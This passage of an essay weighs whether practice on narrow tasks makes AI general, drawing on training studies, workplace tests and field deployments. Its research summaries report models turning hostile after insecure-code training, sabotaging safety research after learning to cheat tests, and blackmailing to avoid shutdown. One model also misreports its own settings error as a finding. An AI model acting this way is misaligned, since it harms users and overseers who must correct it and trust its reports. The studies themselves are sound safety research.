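| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures count correct steps, not completed routes. The fine-tuned model's fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably means that it kept giving compass directions, which no longer counted. "Generalizes" is too strong a word for the card game result, since the RL model still failed 85% of the time. Chu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model before starting RL, and found that it needed this to give answers in a consistent format.

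The problems RL learns from may also give it an advantage. In the version that Huan and colleagues used, the model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that beat the average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. RL therefore concentrates on problems of middling difficulty without anyone selecting them. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, also looks for the explanation in the data, and proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the fine-tuning examples. It cites evidence that small models can reason better after fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers than after RL. The method itself may therefore matter less than the titles of these papers suggest.

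Transfer also depends on the target task. In 2025 Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six fields and compared RL on one field with RL on others. Models improved easily at maths, programming and science after training on other fields, but needed direct training to get much better at logic puzzles, predicting simulation outcomes and reading tables. Cheng and colleagues noted that the original training of general models includes a great deal of maths, programming and science, and much less material from the other three fields.

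Transfer seems easiest, then, when a model has already partly learned the other task from broad text. All these experiments started with a general model, so they are good evidence that practice at one task can improve a model that is already broad, but none of them turned a narrow system into a broad one. A narrow system such as a chess program has no partial knowledge of chemistry for practice to bring out.

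### Bad habits that carry over

Training on one narrow task can also cause unwanted behavior on others. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. When the researchers then asked the model a selected set of questions on unrelated subjects, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published an expanded version of the work in January 2026.

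The researchers also trained a model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become hostile, though the code was just as insecure, so writing insecure code was not the cause of the first model's hostility. The most likely explanation is that the first model had learned to act like an assistant that would secretly harm its user, and continued to do so in other situations.

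In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from ordinary coding practice, without training the model on sabotage. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with RL on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other settings. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Most of the misbehavior in other settings disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on the training tasks.

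These results should worry anyone who hopes practical training will produce general ability. They confirm that training on a few thousand examples of one job can change how a model acts in very different situations. But the most widespread change was in the model's character, and becoming hostile doesn't make an assistant better at law or medicine.

### Teaching reasons instead of test answers

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to make good behaviour spread in the same way. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes seriously misbehaved in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well.

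They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 such examples. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with a larger set of 85 million tokens (pieces of words).

In the next set of training examples, which were less like the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. The assistant has no tools and no chance to do anything bad itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour as much as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had.

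The difference was clearer in a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of bad behaviour. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour there, and the model that learned from advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on test-like scenarios, almost never committed blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

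Training on this kind of advice helped little unless Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

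What a model learns from practice also depends on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, first trained two models on different documents about the principles behind good behaviour, then gave both the same fine-tuning on that behaviour. The two models could end up with different values.

Most of the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues used fine-tuning, and some of that training generalised very well, which counts against any simple rule that reinforcement learning generalises and fine-tuning only memorises. The content of the examples mattered more than the training method, and training on explanations generalised better than training on demonstrations. The same is plausibly true of practical skills. A model might learn more from an accountant's reasons than from finished accounts, for example, but these experiments tested behaviour rather than ability.

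### Patel's argument from what companies do

By late 2025 AI companies were buying large numbers of RL environments to teach their models particular office skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argued that this was a sign that general intelligence was far away, since people don't have to practice on every piece of software they might need. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, Patel reasoned, this training is pointless, and if they won't, general intelligence is not close.

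Patel illustrates the problem with a conversation at a dinner. A biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way and she would have a different small task the next week. In Patel's view, employers value people because nobody has to build a training program for each of these tasks.

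One counterargument Patel considered was that companies only need enough of this training to build an automated AI researcher, which can then work out how to make machines learn as people do. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He also pointed out that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides.

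The other was that teaching a skill once, in training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately for every customer. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but thought most jobs depend heavily on knowledge of a particular company, which central training can't supply.

The argument is weak evidence of what companies expected, and weaker evidence of what was possible. A company that believed AI that learns like a human was three years away would still want to sell a model that could use Excel and make slides this year, even if teaching it those skills was a strange way to automate research. The revenue would help fund that research, and the company's forecast might be wrong.

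### Whether enough practice teaches a model to learn

A more direct reply is that enough varied practice may teach a model how to learn. A model trained on ten tasks can memorise ten solutions, but with ten thousand tasks it may be easier to learn habits that work on all of them, such as reading the instructions, trying something small and checking the result. If so, training on many separate tasks, which Patel regarded as a sign of failure, would produce the ability he thought was missing.

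Training models on some tasks has improved their performance on others. GPT-3 learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt by predicting varied text, although nobody trained it specifically to do so. Chu and colleagues cite FLAN, a 2022 project in which Google researchers fine-tuned a model on many kinds of instruction and found that it got better at following kinds it had not been trained on. Variety also improved Claude's behaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to training conversations in which the tools were of no use, the model behaved better in tests where it did use tools.

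The evidence that models learn from experience was still weak in July 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play a complex board game called Earthborne Rangers, and reported little sign that they learned from earlier attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, did far better at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, where it usually needed fewer actions than a typical person. That is good evidence for the reply, although working out a small game is much easier than learning a job over several months and remembering it.

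Companies can also get better results at a game by training a new model, which is easy to mistake for the old model learning. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. This is impressive progress, but the results come from different models, so they don't show that any one model improved over time, as a human player would.

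Patel also cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that RL would need about a million times more computation to give a boost like the step from one GPT generation to the next. Ord worked from the few figures that companies had published, so the estimate is rough. If it is anywhere near right, companies will have to find better ways to use RL, because they cannot increase computation a million times.

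### Why Patel changed his forecast

On 13 November, Patel (2026) announced a new forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

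The main reason was mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. Patel argues that AI research is even better suited to this kind of ability than mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts and understanding, which AI rarely supplies, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. It can measure that, and can make a lot of progress by persistently combining known ideas.

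Patel also cites signs that research is already speeding up. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of its research as a whole, but progress on well-defined tasks can speed up even when there are delays elsewhere.

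In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel accepts a counterargument he had found implausible a year earlier. He expects models that excel at AI research to invent better ways of training, and expects those methods to produce general ability. This does not require skill at AI research to carry over to other tasks, such as editing video. He says that AIs are still worse than people at almost everything, and calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor".

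He bases this partly on the history of the transformer. He adds that reasoning models, which researchers first developed on school maths and simple programming problems, also proved useful in many fields.

One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a model cannot cheat. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. That seems right for some abilities, but a model's judgement about which experiment to run is much harder to score. The poor results in Owen and Bye's test are also a reason for caution, though newer models could do better.

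Other forecasters disagree. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to find out how much of its staff's work AI models can do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a first round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

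The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. All of their results would have needed revision or rejection if an employee had submitted them. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than at work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic, it produced a cluttered chart even though it could look at many earlier graphics, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

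In another task, Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person might also make the small mistake in the settings, but a competent researcher who saw so many blank answers would check the settings before writing about them.

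Benchmarks had given little indication of this. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index, which Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down by field. Astra set a record of 170 in maths but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Its lead in maths did not carry over even to programming, and it had no advantage over Fable 5.1 in Epoch's office work either.

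In November Epoch tested newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of the six met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on the index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

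Models that can prove theorems no person had proved still show these weaknesses of judgement. The problem resembles the one in Patel's example of the biologist, because much of the work consisted of small decisions that depended on how one organisation does things.

We can't tell from the test why these skills are missing, since only the developers know what they trained the models on. The test also somewhat understates progress, because Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try, and now partly automates that step. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in about a month while OpenAI's did not change. Anthropic may have found a way to make skills carry over to other tasks, or it may just have trained Fable 5.2 on more office work, and the scores would look the same either way.

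## What narrow systems have achieved on health, poverty and disaster problems

Supporters of deploying narrow systems first say that these systems can help people now. Field trials test this much better than benchmarks do, because an accurate program can still help nobody if a clinic's internet connection fails or a flood warning goes to people without phones. The same projects also give some evidence on whether practical work leads to general intelligence. If it does, developers of general models should have found something in that work to use.

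### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, or breast X-ray. Most mammograms show no cancer, and radiologists are scarce. According to Lund University, the MASAI trial used software to decide which images needed a second reader.

The software, Transpara, is a neural network built to read mammograms. It gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads those that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10. The software also marks suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

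Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to standard reading. An interim analysis covered the first 80,033. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Results for the whole trial were stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the detection rates and reports that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and HealthDay (2026) gives the rates of interval cancer:

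| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines interval cancers as those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Interval cancers matter because a program can raise its detection rate just by finding tumours that would never have caused harm. The figures in the table show that screening caught about 80% of all cancers with AI (6.4 ÷ 7.95) and 74% without it (5.0 ÷ 6.76).

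According to the announcement on ecancer, a cancer news site, AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. The difference was about 11 women among the 53,000 in each group, and it was not statistically significant. The trial showed that interval cancers were no more common with AI. This result is weaker, but still useful because AI saved so much reading.

Most of the additional 1.4 cancers detected per 1,000 would have caused symptoms more than two years later or not at all. If all of them would have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 1.4 per 1,000, but they fell by only 0.2. The expert panel considers the extra detections a benefit because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Only longer follow-up can show whether finding them saves lives.

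*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammogram reader on past screening images. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was nearly the same for both versions (44.5% and 45.0%). Other programs had reached about the same overall accuracy, so software alone may not be able to get much more from these images. The study suggests that the remaining problem may be how best to combine the software with radiologists.

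### Eye screening in Thailand

Clinic conditions mattered much more in Thailand. Google had developed a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. The model had performed about as well as specialists on stored photographs. Thai nurses were already photographing patients' eyes, but patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read them. The model could give a result within minutes.

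In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported on the use of the company's model for detecting diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics. The model rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to assess, partly because few clinics had a room they could darken. When it rejected an image, the patient had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they could miss a day's work to make the trip. Slow internet connections also made patients wait longer.

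Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues later tested the model on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. They reported in 2022 that it found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while specialists reading the same photographs found 84.8%, with about the same rate of false alarms. In 2024 Google licensed the model to companies in Thailand and India. Neither study measured whether fewer people went blind, which also depends on whether patients can get treatment.

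### Choosing whom to call in India

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers by phone. About 90% of the women live below the international poverty line, and about 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can call women to encourage them to keep listening, but there are far more women than the workers can call.

Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe SAHELI, the system that chose whom to call. Each week it works as follows:

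1. It records whether each woman listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds.
2. A neural network uses her registration details, such as age, education, income and stage of pregnancy, to predict how likely she is to listen the following week, with and without a call. It makes separate predictions for weeks when she has been listening and weeks when she has not.
3. The system converts these probabilities into a score for how much a call would help.
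4. It puts the women with the highest scores on the health workers' call list.

Mathematicians call this a restless bandit problem because each woman is like a slot machine (a "one-armed bandit") whose condition changes even when nobody plays it. With 3,000 women who are each either listening or not, there are 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible situations, far too many to plan for one by one. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed scoring each machine separately. If the planner earned a bonus for every week it left a woman alone, her Whittle index would be the smallest bonus at which calling her is no better than leaving her alone, so a high index means that a call is worth a lot.

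Suppose that none of three women listened this week and that the charity can call only one of them:

| Woman | Chance of listening next week without a call | Chance with a call | Chance of continuing once she listens | Extra weeks of listening from the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 5% | 10% | 65% | 0.125 |
| Bina | 30% | 70% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Chitra | 20% | 50% | 90% | 1.0 |

A call raises Chitra's chance of listening next week by 0.30. Listening in one week then makes her 0.70 more likely to listen in the next (0.90 − 0.20), so the gain is 0.21 in the second week, 0.147 in the third, and so on. The total is:

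0.30 ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 1 extra week

The system would call Chitra. Asha is the most likely to stop listening altogether, but a call would barely help her. Bina responds best at first but soon drops out again. The numbers in the last column equal the Whittle index if future weeks count as much as the present one and if a call helps less when a woman is already listening. SAHELI gives later weeks somewhat less weight.

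The developers first trained the network to predict the probabilities as accurately as possible. They later used decision-focused learning, which trained it to produce the call list that would have worked best on past records. In the example, a small error about Asha would do no harm because she would still come last, but an error that put Bina ahead of Chitra would waste the call.

Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested the early version for seven weeks in a study of 23,003 women. Each group that received calls got about 225 a week. Compared with no calls, calls chosen by AI reduced the fall in listening by 32%, while calls in order of enrolment reduced it by 5%. The difference between the two methods was less certain, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time if they were equally good (p =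 0.098).

In a later trial with 9,000 women, the decision-focused version reduced the fall in listening by 31% and the early version by 10%. With 1,800 calls, the decision-focused version added about 560 weeks of listening in total, or roughly one week for every three calls, which is a modest gain for the health workers' time.

It is less clear whether the extra listening improved anyone's health. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 trial with 34,453 women and a survey of about 1,550 of them after they had given birth. In the first two of the trial's three groups, 30.6% of the women who had received calls were still taking calcium pills, compared with 24.4% of similar women who had not (p = 0.041). For iron pills, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). More of the women who had received calls could also report their baby's weight (p = 0.008).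 The third group showed no significant difference.

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the calls improved health behaviour, but the evidence is fairly weak. They compared answers to 22 questions, and about one would be expected to reach p < 0.05 by chance. They surveyed only women who had answered the health worker's call, and compared them with women whom nobody had tried to call. People who answer such calls may be more likely to take their pills anyway. The comparison was also with no calls at all, so any benefit could have come from the calls themselves rather than from using AI to choose whom to call.

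SAHELI served more than 350,000 mothers between 2022 and 2025. It was limited mainly by how many calls staff could make. In the trial with 9,000 women, staff could call only 300 of the 3,000 women in a group each week, so a perfect ranking would have improved the choice of whom to call but not increased the number reached.

### Cash aid in Togo

In 2020 the government of Togo wanted to send cash to poor people in rural areas during the pandemic, but it had no list of who was poor. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped it choose recipients in two steps, described in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They first used wealth estimates based on satellite images to identify the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative areas. To find the poorest people in those cantons, they then surveyed a sample of phone users about how they lived, trained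 a model to link the answers to patterns of phone use, and applied it to the other phone users.

The programme could pay 29% of people in the eligible areas. Among phone users there, the model would miss 53% of the poorest 29%, compared with 61% if the programme gave priority to the poorest districts and 67% if it chose by canton. A full household survey would probably have worked better, but Togo did not have one. When the phone records or the model were about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were actually poor fell by 10–14%.

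Aiken and colleagues also estimated how many people dropped out at each stage. Of every 100 eligible voters, about 40 tried to register for the programme and 72% of those succeeded, leaving 29. If the model picked out 47% of the poor people who had registered, the money would reach about 14 of every 100 poor voters. A perfect model would have raised that to 29, while the existing model would have reached 47 if everyone had registered. The calculation is rough because the same people may face several obstacles, but it suggests that registration was a bigger problem than the model's accuracy. Many people also had no phone. In rural areas, 71% of men owned one, but only 33% of women did.

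The payments were small and helped a little. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty, describes one with 49,083 people in *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*. Five monthly payments of about $13 to $15.50 raised food security by 0.064 standard deviations and mental health by 0.072. The phone data that had helped choose recipients could not reliably measure how much the money helped them.

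J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* reports that a 2025 pilot in Malawi using the approach reached 12,800 households and cut the time needed to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half. Organisations have also adapted the approach in Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* that household surveys choose recipients more accurately than phone data, but that phone data is more cost-effective when a programme has a small budget relative to the number of households it must check. Togo, for example, had $4 million for about 154,000 registered people, or $26 each. J-PAL puts the usual cost of checking a household at $10 to $50, so a survey could have used up much or all of the budget.

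### Flood forecasts and the people who never received them

Forecasters usually adjust a flood model to each river using years of gauge measurements. Only a few percent of the world's river basins have gauges, and poor countries tend to have the fewest. Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts*, trained a single model on data from 5,680 gauges around the world. It uses the past year's weather, the weather forecast and facts about the land to predict a river's flow for the next seven days, so it can forecast rivers where nobody has measured the flow.

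The researchers tested this at gauges and in years they had left out of the model's training. They compared the model with GloFAS, the leading global system, which had already used some of the test data. For floods of a size that occurs about once every one, two or five years, the AI model's five-day forecasts were at least as reliable as GloFAS's same-day forecasts.

The forecasts still contained many errors. Nearing and colleagues scored them by combining the share of warnings that were right with the share of floods that had a warning, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For five-year floods, the AI model averaged 0.46 in the South West Pacific, its best region, and 0.21 in South America, its worst. GloFAS averaged 0.15 there. The researchers think more river measurements would be the best way to improve both kinds of model.

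Google's forecasts covered more than 80 countries in 2023. By 2026, they covered about 150 countries and more than two billion people, according to Matias and Brandt's *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (2026).

People in areas covered by flood forecasts may receive a warning late or not at all. A 2019 survey found that only about one in five people in villages in the Indian state of Bihar used a smartphone. J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* describes a randomised trial in 319 groups of villages. All of them had access to Google's phone alerts, and some also had trained volunteers who passed the alerts on. In a survey of 634 households after the 2022 flood season, those in villages with volunteers had received 2.37 more alerts on average, an increase of 290%. This implies an average of about 0.8 alerts without volunteers and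 3.2 with them.

The warnings also seem to have changed what people did. J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports that, away from the river, households in villages with volunteers were 42.8% more likely to protect themselves before a flood. The published results do not yet cover health or income, but they suggest that in Bihar, paying people to pass on warnings may do more good than improving the forecasts further.

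### A general model in Kenyan clinics

General models can also help with social problems, and they have some of the same limits. In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues at OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic company, reported a study of 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's general model GPT-4o. It checked their notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a possible serious mistake. The clinicians still made every decision.

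Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Slightly fewer of their patients still felt unwell afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI helped run the study and sells the model, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

Like the villages in Bihar, the clinics needed people to make the technology useful. At first, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved. After Penda gave them coaching and feedback, the share of visits that ended with a red warning fell from more than a third to about a fifth.

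This is a problem for the narrow-first claim. A clinic may see a cough, a rash, a pregnancy and a broken arm in one morning, and buying and maintaining a separate program for each would be impractical. The need for help now can therefore justify general models as well as narrow ones. Supporters who still prefer narrow systems in clinics would have to rely on their arguments about control and safety, or on cost. Narrow systems are better suited to breast screening and flood forecasting, where the job is the same every time.

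### What limited the benefit, and what general models gained

| Narrow system | What mainly limited the benefit | What other systems later used |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, Sweden | Radiologists' time, and cancers the software could not detect | No known use in general models |
| Eye screening, Thailand | Clinic conditions and access to specialists | Similar photographs helped train a medical model |
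| Health calls, India | Staff to make the calls | Related methods in health care in Uganda |
| Cash aid, Togo | Registration and phones, then the model's accuracy | The same approach in other aid programmes |
| Flood forecasts | River data, and getting warnings to people | A benchmark for other flood models |

In Thailand and India, and in Togo by the rough calculation above, people and institutions limited the benefit more than the model did. Sweden and the flood forecasts are mixed cases. A perfect flood model would be far better than today's, but its warnings would still not have reached many people in Bihar.

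This also weakens part of the case for waiting for more powerful AI. A system that read eye photographs better than any human would not have darkened the room or shortened the trip to a specialist. But more general systems could remove some of these limits. A model that could hold a reassuring phone conversation in Hindi or Marathi might let ARMMAN call every woman each week. Verma and colleagues think health workers contribute empathy and cultural understanding that the scheduling system lacks, and a trial could test how much of that would be lost if a voice model made the calls.

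The five systems offer little support for the claim that solving practical problems leads to general intelligence. None is known to have contributed a new method to general models. Eye screening contributed a little data, as Google trained the image-processing part of its medical model MedGemma partly on photographs from diabetic eye screening. But MedGemma is an adapted general model, so the photographs added medical skill to a system that was already broad.

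The other methods have been applied to similar problems. *AIFL* (2026) describes a new global flood model that uses the same kind of network as Google's model, which the paper cites as a strong benchmark. Researchers have also trained a model on many restless bandit problems so that it can handle new ones. It is broader than SAHELI but still only allocates scarce resources.

More often, narrow systems borrowed from general-purpose AI. The flood model is an LSTM, a general-purpose network developed decades earlier. General models now help build narrow systems too. To forecast flash floods in cities, Google needed records of past floods that no gauge had measured. Google's *Groundsource* explains that the company's general model, Gemini, identified 2.6 million floods in decades of public reports, and that Google used these records to train a forecasting model. The records are far from perfect.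 ITU's *Disaster risk knowledge* reports that in a manual check, 60% had both the right place and the right time, and 82% were accurate enough to be useful. ARMMAN's research partners have also tried using language models to let health staff change the system's priorities in ordinary words.

Five well-known projects are a small, unrepresentative sample, and nobody built them to advance general AI. Companies also do not publish everything that goes into their models. The count is therefore only mild evidence against the modest version of the path claim, but it is stronger evidence against expecting any particular health or aid project to contribute to general models.

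## How AI companies divide effort between products and capability research

Revenue from a product can help fund the next general model, even if the model learns nothing from the product. The companies that build the leading general models also sell them, so each has to decide how much of its computing power and staff to devote to customers.

### What a product earns and what it costs

Products also show developers where a model fails. But they use chips and engineering time that could otherwise go to research. A company that tracks what its users like may also train its models to be likeable at the expense of other qualities.

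Whether products slow research down depends largely on how much they earn. Imagine a laboratory whose investors pay for 100 units of computing power every year. It uses 20% of whatever it has to serve users and the rest for research. Each unit of serving earns enough to rent r extra units the following year:

next year's compute = 100 + r × compute used for serving this year

This table, with invented numbers, shows how many units the laboratory can spend on research:

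| Units earned back per unit served (r) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No products | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 88 | 89 | 257 |
| 2 | 80 | 112 | 125 | 317 |
| 5 | 80 | 160 | 240 | 480 |

Over three years, the laboratory does more research in total by serving customers if r is more than about 1.6. If r is exactly 1, research climbs back toward 100 units a year but never makes up for the early loss. But a laboratory that expected to build a superintelligence within a year would have no financial reason to serve customers, however large r was.

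Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and an estimated third or less on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Its revenue in the same six months was $16.3 billion, according to the quarterly figures in Sacra's *Anthropic*, which by that estimate is more than $5 for each dollar spent on compute for customers.

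That is not quite the same as an r of 5, because revenue also has to cover salaries and other costs. And customers pay for Claude because earlier research made it good. If Anthropic moved all its chips to serving, it would soon be selling a worse model than its rivals and earning less from each chip.

Still, customers seem to have paid for most of Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion. OpenAI relied much more on investors in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists OpenAI's reported revenue that year as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, so customers covered only 38% of costs.

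*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a "compute feedback loop", in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more compute, which makes better AI. It estimates that the two companies' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. One explanation it considers is that coding agents became good enough for many more people to pay for them. If so, one practical field has done a lot to finance general models, whether or not coding skill carries over to other fields.

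The chip supply limits how fast this loop can run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. They can grow quickly for a while by taking a larger share, but after that they will have to wait for manufacturers to make more chips. Anthropic is already paying extra for computing power. According to Sacra, the ratio of its revenue to its compute and infrastructure costs fell from 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third, mainly because it had bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

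### Selling to businesses and selling to everyone

Anthropic concentrates on coding and business customers. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center". According to Sacra, by September 2026, 74% of its revenue came from customers who each spent at least $100,000 a year. Most of its revenue comes from usage fees, so it earns more when customers give its models longer tasks.

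Anthropic sees these sales as part of a plan to build much more capable AI. Mowshowitz interprets the documents for its share sale to mean that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Its coding product is useful for that research as well as for customers.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of advanced AI. This leaves its managers a great deal of freedom in dividing up its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how they divide theirs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute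 in July*, Anthropic estimated that safety work took 6% of its research compute in a single week. Most of the other 94% presumably went to making models more capable.

OpenAI sells to businesses too, but it is best known for ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022 as a research preview. Sacra reports that by August 2026 more than a billion people used it every week, many of them for free. Free users bring in little money directly, though they may pay later or see advertisements. They also give the company a lot of information about how people use AI, which fits its policy of iterative deployment, since that policy depends on learning from use.

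### Companies that put research first

A company that puts research ahead of products needs a patient funder, and Google DeepMind had Google. Its founders used to summarize their plan as solving intelligence first and then using it to solve everything else. In 2019 the laboratory, then called DeepMind, lost £477 million, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of the laboratory's debt.

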